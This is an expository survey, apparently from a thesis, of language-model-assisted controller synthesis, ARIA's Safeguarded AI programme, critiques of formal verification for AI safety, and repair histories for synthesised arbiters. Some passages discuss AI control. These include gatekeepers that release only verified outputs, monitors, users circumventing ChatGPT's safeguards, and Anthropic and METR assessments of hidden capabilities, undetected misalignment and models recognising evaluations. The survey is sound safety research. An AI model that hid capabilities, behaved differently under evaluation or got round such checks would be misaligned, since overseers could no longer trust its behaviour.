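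Robotics researchers divide the work in the same way. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) repairs robot controllers when the environment breaks the assumptions behind them. Purely formal repair takes too much computation when there are many states, so INPROVF describes the controller and its environment in ordinary language, uses a language model to propose repairs, and checks the repairs with formal methods.

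### One program for any number of clients

The completion detector's specification fixes the number of clients at 27. A hardware designer would prefer one program that works for any n. Constructing such a program is called parameterised synthesis, and it is undecidable for LTL. The program is easy to express in Verilog, because a module can declare n as a parameter. For the detector, the solution is nearly the same as the one for 27 clients, with n in place of 27.

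Böttger (2023) had already tried language models on parameterised specifications in a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, by showing the model a few solved examples. Classic algorithms work only for fairly small values of the parameter n, and Böttger was looking for a way to handle larger ones.

Schmitt and colleagues derived 57 parameterised specifications from the competition benchmarks. Over three runs, Gemini solved an average of 35.0 without feedback and 38.3 with it, while GPT-5.5 averaged 35.7 either way. Writing a general program was only slightly harder for the models than writing one for the largest n in the benchmarks. On those fixed-size problems, Gemini solved 38.3, GPT-5.5 solved 41.0, and ltlsynt and SemML each solved 19.

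However, "solved" has a weaker meaning for the general programs. Verifying a program for every n is undecidable too, so nuXmv checked it only for individual values, up to the largest in the benchmarks. Passing these checks does not prove that the program is correct for larger n. For example, a round-robin arbiter that stores the number of the next client in five bits would pass every check up to n = 27. It would work for up to 32 clients, but with 33, the last one would never get a grant.

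An engineer who needs 20 clients can still rely on the program if nuXmv has verified it for n = 20. For any value of n that nobody has checked, the program is well tested but not proven correct.

### Starting from ordinary language

Few engineers write temporal logic fluently, so Schmitt and colleagues wrote a plain English description of each of the 57 specifications, with n set to its largest value, and gave these to Gemini. In one version of the experiment, Gemini first translated the description into TLSF, a step called automatic formalisation, and then wrote Verilog from that. In the other, it wrote Verilog directly from the description.

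The original specifications provided an independent check on the programs. On average, 30.0 of the 57 programs satisfied the original specification when Gemini formalised the English description first, and 31.7 did when it skipped that step. Gemini had solved 38.3 when given the original formulas, about seven more than its better result from English. Both results from English are still well above the 19 that the symbolic tools solved from the formulas.

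The formalisations themselves were less reliable. Schmitt and colleagues compared them with the originals using a tool from the Spot library.

| Outcome of the automatic formalisation | Average number out of 57 |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 9.3 |
| Not equivalent | 8.7 |
| Undecided after 30 minutes | 26.3 |
| Still malformed after three attempts | 12.7 |

Only 18 comparisons produced a result, and about half found a difference. The hardest formulas probably timed out, so this proportion is weak evidence about the undecided comparisons.

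A formula that differs from the original may still be correct, because the English may allow both readings. For example, "every request is eventually followed by a grant" could mean G(r → F g), which accepts a grant in the same step as the request, or G(r → X F g), which requires a later one. Any controller that satisfies the second, stricter formula also satisfies the first. A malformed formula can also be useful, since Gemini sometimes ignored the syntax errors and wrote a correct program. Repairing the syntax sometimes made the result worse, because Gemini focused on the grammar and changed the meaning.

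On average, 33.7 finished programs passed the model checker against Gemini's own formalisation, but only 25.7 of those also passed against the original specification. The remainder, about one in four, may include some correct programs on which the second check timed out. An ordinary project has no original formula to compare with, so an engineer who relied on the formalisation alone would have accepted all 33.7, including any that the model checker had correctly verified against a wrong formula.

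Writing Verilog directly does not avoid this problem, since the engineer still needs a formula to verify the program against. Schmitt and colleagues therefore consider the intermediate specification necessary, even though it did not improve the success rate. People can read it, resolve ambiguities and correct it before verification.

*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (2026) uses a language model only to translate the requirements into LTL. A formal synthesis algorithm then constructs the controller from the resulting formula. The controller is correct by construction with respect to that formula, but the language model's translation is not guaranteed to match the requirements.

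### Failed candidates as a derivation history

A repair loop produces a series of candidates, each with the counterexample that ruled it out. This series resembles a derivation history. Schmitt and colleagues use the counterexamples only to repair programs and do not present the series as an explanation, so its value to a human reader is inferred from how the loop works.

An invented run for the two-client arbiter shows what such a series could contribute. The specification requires mutual exclusion, and the arbiter must eventually grant every request, even if the client stops requesting first.

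| Candidate | What it does | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grants on request, with client 0 first if both request | Both clients request once, then stop. Client 1 never gets a grant |
| 2 | Also remembers that client 1 is waiting and serves it at the next step | Client 0 requests again at that next step, then stops. Its second request never gets a grant |
| 3 | Also remembers that client 0 is waiting and serves it at the next step | None |

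The final arbiter has two bits of memory, and the series shows which failure removing each one would bring back. Neither the proof of correctness nor the finished Verilog contains this information.

Actual runs would often provide much less. GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 of its 1,467 specifications at the first attempt, so 95% of them have no series of failed candidates. Any earlier drafts exist only in the model's reasoning, which no model checker has examined. The remaining runs have at most two failed candidates. A harder specification or a weaker model would give a longer history, though not necessarily one that is easier to follow.

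A counterexample also gives only part of the reason for a revision. It shows why the old candidate was rejected, but not why the new one looks as it does. The method doesn't limit how much the model may change between attempts, and if the model rewrites the whole program, the reader cannot tell which change removed the error. The invented series is easy to follow because each step adds one thing. Symbolic tools that search for minimal repairs and justify each one also keep changes small, and a repair loop could aim for this by asking the model for the smallest change that removes the counterexample.

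*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (2026) describes FOUNDRY, a prototype in which a language model proposes rules for a software design and a bounded model checker returns counterexamples. The checker examines behaviour only up to a fixed limit. If FOUNDRY runs out of attempts, it saves the last candidate and the verification results for inspection. A derivation history would require saving every candidate, including those that led to a success, but this would be fairly simple.

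The language model could also supply the missing reasons in words, but these would need checking too. In *TempoBench*, Holzer, Fishell and colleagues (2025) gave several models Mealy machines synthesised from competition specifications. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 got 96% of the steps right when simulating a machine, but when it had to name the inputs necessary for a given output, it got only 32% right.

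One example is a program that manages code reviews. On the first day, the tests pass and a reviewer approves, so the change proceeds. Both inputs are necessary. On the second day, the tests fail and nobody approves, and the program puts the change on hold. It would have done so whatever the inputs were, because it has only one possible transition that day. Blaming the failed tests would therefore be wrong, though plausible. In more than 94% of their causal errors, the models listed inputs that had made no difference.

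Holzer and colleagues computed the correct answers with an algorithm that changes the inputs and tests whether the output changes. A tool could use the same method to check a model's stated reasons before adding them to a derivation history.

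## Safeguarded AI: a programme for guarantees based on specifications

A model checker can verify an arbiter written by a language model because a few formulas state what the arbiter must do for any requests its clients make. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want comparable guarantees for AI systems in general, including ones that drive cars or diagnose patients. They argue that testing alone cannot provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail for months, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

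### World model, specification and verifier

The framework adds three components to the AI system. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, and the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

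The arbiter hardly needs a world model, because its specification, G(r → F g), relates inputs to outputs, and an engineer can check it without knowing anything about the clients. Checking "the car never injures anyone" requires a model that predicts which steering commands lead to injuries, since that specification concerns the outcomes of the controller's outputs.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each component by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

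| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | Trained black-box simulator | Human judges | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | Learned generator of causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | Standard set of tests |
| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formulas for limited properties | Tests with randomised scenarios |
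| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | Logic with neural components for some human concepts | Automated search for inputs that cause failures |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts written by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
| 6 | – | Hand-written formulas for comprehensive properties | Sampling that would cover every input if it ran forever |
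| 7 | – | Everything humans might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known bound on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | Sound bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to check |

The three scales are independent, and only verifiers at level 8 or above give strong guarantees. The two-client arbiter does well on the world-model and verifier scales, but its specification is only at level 3. Its guarantee covers every input sequence, which comes close to level 5 for the world model, and a person can check its four-node annotation by hand, which is level 10 for the verifier.

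### Synthesised systems and verified outputs

The framework does not prescribe how developers build the AI system. One option is to synthesise it from the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues say they build on earlier work that includes correct-by-construction program synthesis and automated planners that return a plan with a guarantee that it meets the specification.

They also suggest replacing neural networks, or their most important modules, with conventional software that a tool can verify. An AI system could write this software or extract it from a trained network. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a small example in which a network learned to add numbers. An automated tool turned the learned algorithm into Python, and the researchers proved that the code adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training set.

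The other option is to keep the trained system as it is and verify its outputs. The AI proposes an action, a plan or a program, and a gate releases the proposal only if it passes verification. In one of the framework's examples, a language model translates software from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain classes of security vulnerability. The world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. Nobody has to understand the language model, because a wrong translation fails the check. A shield works the same way but checks one action at a time.

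A system that runs in the physical world also needs a monitor that compares observations with the world model's predictions. If they disagree, the guarantee may no longer apply, and a simpler backup controller has to take over, because switching off the controller of a moving car, for example, would not be safe.

### ARIA's original plan and its change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, and David Dalrymple was its first director. The original plan had three parts: tools for writing models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to produce an AI that could use the tools; and applications in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. Together they would demonstrate a "gatekeeper", a workflow in which a powerful AI can affect the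 world only through verified outputs. ARIA hoped a successful demonstration would build consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only this way.

For the machine-learning part, ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered one organisation a grant of £18 million, with applications due by 1 October 2025. ARIA cancelled the competition shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations, so he now expected that many of the capabilities the grant was meant to develop would arrive soon without it. He already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team.

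ARIA later dropped the planned second call for applications in physical systems too. The call was meant to demonstrate a form of deployment much less risky than a general-purpose chat interface. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the reason was that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". That does more damage to the original idea, because a gatekeeper offers little protection from a dangerous model that people can also use without it.

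Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026. She moves the £18 million into the tools and judges timely international consensus on a gatekeeper less likely than before. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, then hardware and physical control systems. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

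This choice has a good precedent in HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by security testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. One of these components was seL4, the small core of an operating system. But proving software correct has historically scaled poorly to larger programs. ARIA is betting that large numbers of AI agents can change this.

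Some of the planned tools would also record derivation histories. Ammann wants the database of models and proofs to preserve successful paths, branches and dead ends, and to identify the violated constraint when two changes conflict. As AI agents produce more of the proofs, trust depends more on the specifications and assumptions, so people need help auditing them. The thesis presents these records as a design aim, with no evidence yet that they help people understand a system.

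By November 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals on a rolling basis from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a separate partner will attack each verified system. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, the funding notice, lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with decisions due on 30 November. ARIA had not yet announced the winners of an earlier call, which closed in July. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that at least seven of the 22 original theory projects had closed by September and at least 11 were still active. The programme ends in late 2027, which leaves little time to test its approach.

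### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that some specifications are hard to write. Suppose a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice proves harmful depends on many facts about the world, so the specification needs a very detailed world model. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network. "Harm" also has disputed borderline cases. A measurable substitute may track harm well in normal situations but fail once a capable system optimises for that substitute, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

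In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the software engineer Andrew Dickson raises a similar problem with misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people when it appears out of context. A chatbot's developer also cannot know whether an answer will end up in a private email or a political speech, and so cannot know whose minds to model.

Proponents reply that most other approaches to AI safety also have to formalise what a system should do. This is true of training by reward, but it does not make a guarantee about harm possible. A more useful reply is that engineers can specify how the whole system should behave instead of specifying each part. For example, they can specify that a car must not hit a pedestrian without having a formula for recognising one in an image. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ, though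 people would still have to decide which one is right.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits of specifying correct behaviour are fundamental. One result is that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. NP-completeness alone does not rule out practical tools, since LTL synthesis is much harder in the worst case and tools still solve most of the competition's benchmarks. Vagueness is a more serious obstacle, because extra computing power cannot settle what people mean by "harm".

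### When the world model is wrong

Dickson's main objection is that physics and biology are hard to model. To predict whether a new virus would harm people, a model might have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one minimal cell for 20 minutes. Even a perfect model would need data about the starting state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain took Google years and produced 1.4 petabytes. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, estimates that the biology required would take something like a thousand years of progress.

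A commenter on Dickson's essay objected that the actual proposal was narrower, covering only a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Dalrymple and colleagues propose both that synthesiser and an AI that verifies whether any given sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a bound. Dickson's criticism applies to this broader version. A machine that refuses every sequence on a fixed list needs no model of the body, but its proof doesn't cover dangerous sequences missing from the list.

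The framework also allows for uncertainty in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 10,000, this bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. This is one reason to verify a system for a limited period and renew the approval later. The engineers still have to justify their value of ε, and past observations may not be enough if an attacker is looking for situations where the model fails.

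Dalrymple and colleagues also argue, more boldly, that it should be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models, because an AI that could seriously endanger humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably. But a guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, not just the one working plan an attacker needs. And even if an AI contains a good predictive model, that does not give people a model they can audit.

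### Proofs about a model and machines in the world

A correct proof about software does not cover the machine that runs it. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. The proof did not cover a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20% of the total failure risk to software, so perfect software would still leave roughly 80% of the risk.

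The proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser would have to inspect its circuits for defects and back doors, and someone who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect anything. Dickson therefore doubts Dalrymple and colleagues' hope that all parties could check such proofs without needing to trust one another much. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) likewise makes the match between the verified model and the implemented system a criterion for judging formal evidence.

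Proponents accept the problem and want to reduce it by building hardware such as sensors and processors that reveal tampering or erase their secret keys when it occurs. Ammann lists the link between a proof and the actual system as an open research question. In the discussion under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the framework, replied that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be formally verified. This is good advice for a firewall, whose designers can choose simple code and hardware, but it helps less with things nobody designed, such as the human body or public opinion.

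Part of Dickson's essay argues against the promise of zero failure rates, which Dickson takes proponents to be making. The framework doesn't need so strong a claim, because its definition also accepts an upper bound on the probability of failure. Dickson also expected AI to help much more with proofs than with modelling the physical world. ARIA gave other reasons for moving the programme to cybersecurity, but much of the system to be modelled there is itself code.

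### How people check frontier models now

The companies that train the most capable models do not have proofs that these models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) instead argues from a series of likelihoods. For example, it claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and that severe unnoticed misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is very unlikely. The evidence includes tests, monitoring and experience with earlier models. Anthropic lists as one limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

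In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training. Limited capabilities become a weaker reason as models improve. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

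The review was fairly lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR had much more access for a later study, published in November, of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again found that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore have to rely partly on METR's judgement. With a published specification, model and proof, they could check the argument themselves, but they would still need to know that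 it describes the deployed system.

Some researchers are trying to apply formal methods directly to trained models. *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a PLDI keynote abstract, describes certificates for properties such as secure code generation and the risk of catastrophic conversations. These certificates generalise better than benchmark and red-teaming results. A certificate for one such property is still much narrower than a guarantee that a general-purpose model is safe.

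### Where such guarantees are available

Specification-first assurance already works for arbiters, protocols and other finite-state controllers with precise requirements. It also works for selected security-critical software, as seL4 shows, and for physical controllers with few variables and well-understood dynamics, as long as disturbances stay within the modelled bounds. In all these cases, engineers can write down both the requirement and the relevant part of the environment.

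Engineers can obtain guarantees for parts of a self-driving car and for modelled traffic scenarios, but no proof covers everything that happens on a road. A DNA synthesiser that provably rejects a fixed list of sequences looks achievable. Proving that an arbitrary sequence is harmless remains a research aim, as does any general guarantee that an AI assistant or autonomous agent will not cause harm.

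## A two-client arbiter explained step by step: synthesis that records its repairs

A synthesis tool normally returns a finished controller without a record of how it was derived. In October 2020, Baumeister and colleagues presented a method that records this derivation history. It synthesises a controller for some of the properties, then adds the others one at a time. If the controller violates a new property, the tool repairs it with as few changes as possible and pairs the changes with counterexamples that show what was wrong.

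*The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* had already suggested that watching each refinement step makes a controller's behaviour clearer. The incremental tools of the time turned a rough abstraction into a controller. Baumeister and colleagues instead repair a complete controller, so the changes between versions are small enough to explain.

### The third property

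The example begins with the round-robin arbiter, which alternates between granting to client 0 in t0 and to client 1 in t1. The third property, added to mutual exclusion and fairness, forbids grants that nobody requested. For each client i, it requires

(rᵢ R ¬gᵢ) ∧ G(gᵢ → (rᵢ ∨ X(rᵢ R ¬gᵢ)))

R is the "release" operator. The first part keeps a client's grant off up to and including the step of its first request. The second part applies whenever the client has a grant. If the client is also requesting at that step, another grant may follow. Otherwise, the grant must go off at the next step and stay off until the client has made a new request.

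### Five changes and their reasons

The tool repairs the round-robin arbiter in five steps. It may use four states, so t2 and t3 are available in addition to t0 and t1.

| Step | Counterexample in the current arbiter | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody ever requests, but both clients get grants in turn | Grant to nobody in t0 |
| 2 | Nobody ever requests, but client 1 gets a grant at every second step | Stay in t0 while nobody requests |
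| 3 | Client 0 requests at every step, but only client 1 gets grants | From t0, go to t2 if only client 0 requests |
| 4 | Both clients request together again and again, but only client 1 gets grants | From t0, go to t3 if both request |
| 5 | The clients take turns requesting, but only client 1 gets grants | From t1, go to t2 if client 0 requests |

After the first change, t0 grants to nobody, so no reachable state grants to client 0 and the arbiter violates fairness. Steps 3 to 5 fix this by covering the three situations in which client 0 would wait forever. Only the round-robin arbiter, judged by two properties, and the final arbiter, judged by three, are correct, so the versions in between are not usable.

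The final arbiter has these moves:

| State | Grants to | No request | Only client 0 requests | Only client 1 requests | Both request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t0 | Nobody | t0 | t2 | t1 | t3 |
| t1 | Client 1 | t0 | t2 | t0 | t2 |
| t2 | Client 0 | t0 | t0 | t1 | t1 |
| t3 | Client 0 | t1 | t1 | t1 | t1 |

States t2 and t3 both grant to client 0, but in t3 client 1 is still waiting from an earlier step, so t3 always leads to t1. No client waits more than two steps.

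### The wrong target in the drawing

The paper gives two different targets for the fifth change. In its formal example, the arbiter moves from t1 to t2, as in the table above, but in the drawing and the introduction it moves to t3. A check by hand shows that only t2 works.

Suppose client 1 requests at the first step, client 0 requests at the second, and nobody requests after that. The arbiter grants to client 1 at the second step. If it then goes to t3, it grants to client 0 at the third step and moves to t1, where client 1 gets a second grant it never requested. If it goes to t2 instead, it grants to client 0 and returns to t0. Changing where t3 leads would not fix the drawing, because after a simultaneous request client 1 is still waiting when the arbiter reaches t3 and needs the move to t1.

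This is a slip in the presentation. The tool would not make it, because its search accepts only controllers that satisfy the whole specification. But the slip shows a weakness in the explanation. Redirecting the transition from t1 to either t2 or t3 removes the fifth counterexample, because client 0 gets its grant either way. The counterexample therefore explains why the transition should no longer go to t0, but not why it should go to t2 rather than t3. Someone who checked all five steps against their counterexamples could still accept the faulty arbiter.

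### Operations, repairs and justifications

Baumeister and colleagues allow two kinds of change, which they call operations. One changes the outputs of a single state. The other redirects a state's transitions on a chosen set of inputs to a single target state. The fifth change above covers two inputs, "only client 0 requests" and "both request", but counts as one operation because both transitions go from t1 to t2. The number of states is fixed in advance, and the tool makes an unused state reachable by redirecting a transition to it.

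A repair is a set of operations that makes the controller satisfy the specification when applied in any order. A minimal repair has the fewest operations.

A justification for a set of operations is a trace that violates the specification and the controller can produce before the operations are applied but not after. It is minimal if no smaller subset of the operations would also remove the trace.

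An explanation is a sequence of steps. Each step consists of one or more operations and a minimal justification for them, which must be a trace of the controller as the earlier steps left it. Together, the steps must use every operation of the minimal repair exactly once.

Some operations have no justification. If a controller has two states that both grant, redirecting transitions between them changes none of its traces, so there is no trace to cite as a justification. Baumeister and colleagues prove, however, that every minimal repair has an explanation.

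The proof applies the operations in groups. While any remain, the current controller must violate the specification, since otherwise the operations already applied would be a smaller repair. It therefore has a counterexample trace. The finished controller satisfies the specification and cannot produce that trace, so the remaining operations together remove it. We then choose a smallest group of them that removes the trace, record the group with the trace, apply it and repeat. Each round uses up at least one operation, so the process ends.

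The theorem does not guarantee a separate reason for each operation. For example, a controller might have three states in a row, of which only the third grants. The specification requires no grant in the first two steps and, if no request ever comes, a grant at the third. Without requests, the controller never leaves its first state. The minimal repair has two operations, which let it move from the first state to the second and from the second to the third without a request. The only counterexample is the trace with no requests and no grants. Either operation alone leaves this trace in place, because the controller either gets stuck in the second state or never reaches it, so the trace can justify the two operations only as a pair.

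### How the tool finds the repair and its reasons

The tool first uses binary search to look for the smallest number of operations that works. A controller with n states has at most n output changes and n² redirections, one for each pair of source and target states, so this number is between 0 and n + n². For four states, the maximum is 20.

For each limit k, the synthesis procedure takes the constraints of bounded synthesis, which describe a correct controller together with its annotation. It adds a constraint that goes through all possible operations in a fixed order, counts the differences from the old controller, and allows at most k of them. A SAT solver, a program that looks for values that make a Boolean formula true, then either finds a suitable controller or proves that none exists within the limit.

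For a fixed k, an algorithm can decide whether a repair exists in time polynomial in the number of states but exponential in k. In theory, a small repair is therefore easier to find than a new controller.

Once it has the minimal repair, the tool goes back to the original controller and works out the explanation in a loop:

1. A bounded model checker finds a counterexample in the current controller.
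2. The tool takes all remaining operations and tries leaving them out one by one. If the others still remove the counterexample, the operation stays out.
3. When it can leave out no more, it records the operations that are left with the counterexample, applies them and returns to the first step.

The outcome can depend on the order in which the tool leaves operations out. In the round-robin arbiter, the first counterexample is the trace on which nobody requests and both clients get grants in turn. Silencing t0 removes this trace, and so does staying in t0 while nobody requests, so either change could come first in the history. The counterexamples can vary too, since the first change is also justified by a trace on which client 1 requests regularly and client 0 gets grants without ever requesting.

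### Five operations or ten

The drawing shows five operations, but the paper's benchmark results list ten for the same extension (three output changes and seven redirections). The counts differ because the drawing starts with the grants and outgoing transitions of t2 and t3 already in place. In the prototype, an unused state starts as a silent self-loop, which grants nothing and returns to itself on every input. The tool therefore needs five more operations: a grant to client 0 in t2, another in t3, and redirections from t2 to t0, from t2 to t1 and from t3 to t1.

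The longer history explains design choices that the drawing doesn't. If the arbiter enters t2 without issuing a grant, client 0 waits there forever, so t2 needs the grant. With the grant on, t2 keeps granting after client 0 has stopped requesting, so it needs the return to t0. If client 1 then requests during the grant, it waits forever, so t2 also needs the move to t1. The five-step version is easier to read partly because it omits the reasons for half of the design.

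The rule about silent states does not fit every result. When the simple arbiter without the third property grows from two clients to four, the paper lists three redirections and no output changes. Some state has to grant to the new clients, so the extra states in that test presumably had the right outputs from the start.

### Running times

Baumeister and colleagues compared their prototype with BoSy, which synthesised a controller from scratch for each extended specification. They ran 27 tests with a limit of two hours each, and the table shows a selection.

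| Extension | States before and after | Operations | Justifications | BoSy, seconds | With explanation, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-client arbiter, third property added | 2, 4 | 10 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Three-property arbiter, two to three clients | 4, 8 | 19 | 19 | 26.1 | 288.2 |
| AMBA encoder, two to four clients | 2, 4 | 12 | 12 | 0.3 | 7.2 |
| AMBA encoder, four to six clients | 4, 6 | 22 | 22 | 5.8 | 973.2 |
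| Load balancer, two to three clients | 3, 6 | 11 | 10 | 6.5 | 49.7 |
| Network handshake, two to three clients | 4, 8 | 17 | 17 | 0.6 | 14.5 |
| Load balancer, three to four clients | 6, unknown | – | – | Timeout | Timeout |

Both tools solved the same 20 tests, but the prototype took about three to 170 times as long. The seven failures include the AMBA bus's arbiter and lock components, even with four clients, and a simple arbiter with eight. So the method produces a history for only one of the smaller parts of the industrial arbiter that made synthesis look promising in 2007, not for the whole arbiter.

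The extra time is surprising because small repairs should be easy to find. Baumeister and colleagues conclude that constraint solving is not the best method when a few operations are enough, and they list several optimisations from other tools they had not yet added.

In 18 of the 20 solved tests, every operation has its own justification. The exceptions are the load balancer in the table and the transmitter of a network protocol, where one trace has to justify two operations.

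Most of the tests add clients, data bits or longer patterns, but the method is meant for adding a property to an otherwise unchanged task. The arbiter in the first row is the clearest example. The histories also grow quickly. The encoder for six clients has only six states, but its last extension takes 22 steps, so a reader might well find the states easier to study. The experiments measured running time and did not involve readers, and the paper leaves visual feedback for users to future work.

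### What the history leaves unexplained

A step in the history shows why the previous version was unacceptable. Since the whole repair is minimal, no other repair uses fewer operations, though some may use the same number.

The final arbiter serves client 0 first if both clients request while it is idle, but the specification does not require this. If t3 instead granted to client 1 and always led to t2, client 1 would go first, and the arbiter would still satisfy all three properties and take ten operations. The fourth counterexample, in which client 0 never gets a grant, would justify either version. An engineer who asks why client 0 wins ties will find a step in the history that deals with simultaneous requests, but the trace in it does not explain the priority. Client 0 wins because the solver happened to find this repair.

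The first controller has no explanation either. Round robin is one of 32 two-state machines that BoSy could have returned. Any arbitrary choice in the first controller that the repairs do not change stays in the final one without an explanation.

The reasons also depend on the order in which the tool adds the properties. Suppose it starts with mutual exclusion and the ban on unrequested grants. A one-state arbiter that never grants anything satisfies both. When the tool adds fairness, the first counterexample shows a client that waits forever. Even if this order led to the same four-state arbiter, the idle state would need no explanation, because it was there from the start. In the published history, the first two repairs produce the idle state. Both accounts would be accurate, but they would explain different parts of the same controller.

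The repair history is most helpful for explaining why the arbiter acts as it does, but only where a counterexample bears on the action. It may also help a reader notice faults. The first arbiter has only two states, so its unrequested grants are easy to spot, whereas the same fault might be hard to see in a large controller. To predict behaviour, a reader relies more on the final machine, which the history does not simplify.

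### Fewer states and fewer cycles

The other way to make a controller easier to understand is to synthesise a simpler one, and there is plenty of room to do so. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* compares hand-written arbiter programs with the output of the synthesis tool Acacia+. Adding a third client adds one check to the hand-written program, which checks each client in turn, but increases the synthesised program from four states to 15.

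Bounded synthesis limits the number of states, but a machine with few states can still have transitions that are hard to follow. *Bounded Cycle Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Klein, 2016) therefore also limits the number of cycles, where a cycle is a path that returns to its starting state without visiting any other state twice. For one component of the AMBA bus controller, the synthesis tool Acacia+ produced a machine with 14 states and 61 cycles. Bounded synthesis produced one with seven states and 19 cycles. Limiting cycles as well gave seven states and seven cycles, the minimum for that many states.

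Some LTL formulas force every correct controller to have a number of cycles that is triply exponential in the formula's length, one exponential more than the worst case for states. But in practice most cycles are avoidable. For a two-client arbiter from the same bus, Acacia+ returned a controller with 26 states and more than five million cycles, although two states and three cycles were enough.

To enforce the limit, the solver must find another certificate along with the controller. It unfolds the state graph into trees, one for each starting state, in which every branch that leads back to the root represents one cycle. This added little time on most of the 14 benchmarks, but for the component with seven cycles the time rose from 8 seconds to 207. Finkbeiner and Klein suggest dividing a system into modules small enough for a programmer to inspect and synthesising each with the fewest possible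 cycles.

They argue that many people understand a program more easily than a temporal formula, so it is hard to justify trusting a program synthesised from a poorly understood specification over a hand-written program that people understand well. Inspecting the synthesised program would help if it were readable. Having fewer cycles plausibly makes it more readable, but they did not test this on programmers.

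Both measures wrongly rank round robin above the three-property arbiter. Round robin has two states and one cycle, while the three-property arbiter has four states and eight cycles, but nearly all of the extra structure is there to respond to requests.

### Marking the tool's own choices

An engineer might accept a complicated controller more readily if they could see which parts the specification requires. *Synthesizing Skeletons for Reactive Systems* (Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2018) proposes that synthesis tools return a skeleton along with the controller. A skeleton is a state machine in which each output is true, false or open. An output is open if the specification allows either value at that point for the same inputs.

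The example builds an arbiter specification one clause at a time. When the specification requires only mutual exclusion, a tool may return an arbiter that never grants, and the skeleton marks both grants as open. The second clause forbids grants at the first step. The never-granting arbiter already satisfies this clause, so it doesn't change, but the skeleton now has both grants fixed to false in the initial state. The third clause requires a grant to the first client one step after each of its requests. A tool may then return an arbiter that never serves the second client, and the open outputs in the skeleton show the engineer that the specification allows this.

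Skeletons are less informative about requirements that have no deadline. Under mutual exclusion and fairness, both grants are open at every step, because any particular grant could come earlier or later. The skeleton is therefore the same as for mutual exclusion alone. Adding the ban on unrequested grants fixes each client's grant to false up to and including its first request, and leaves it open from then on.

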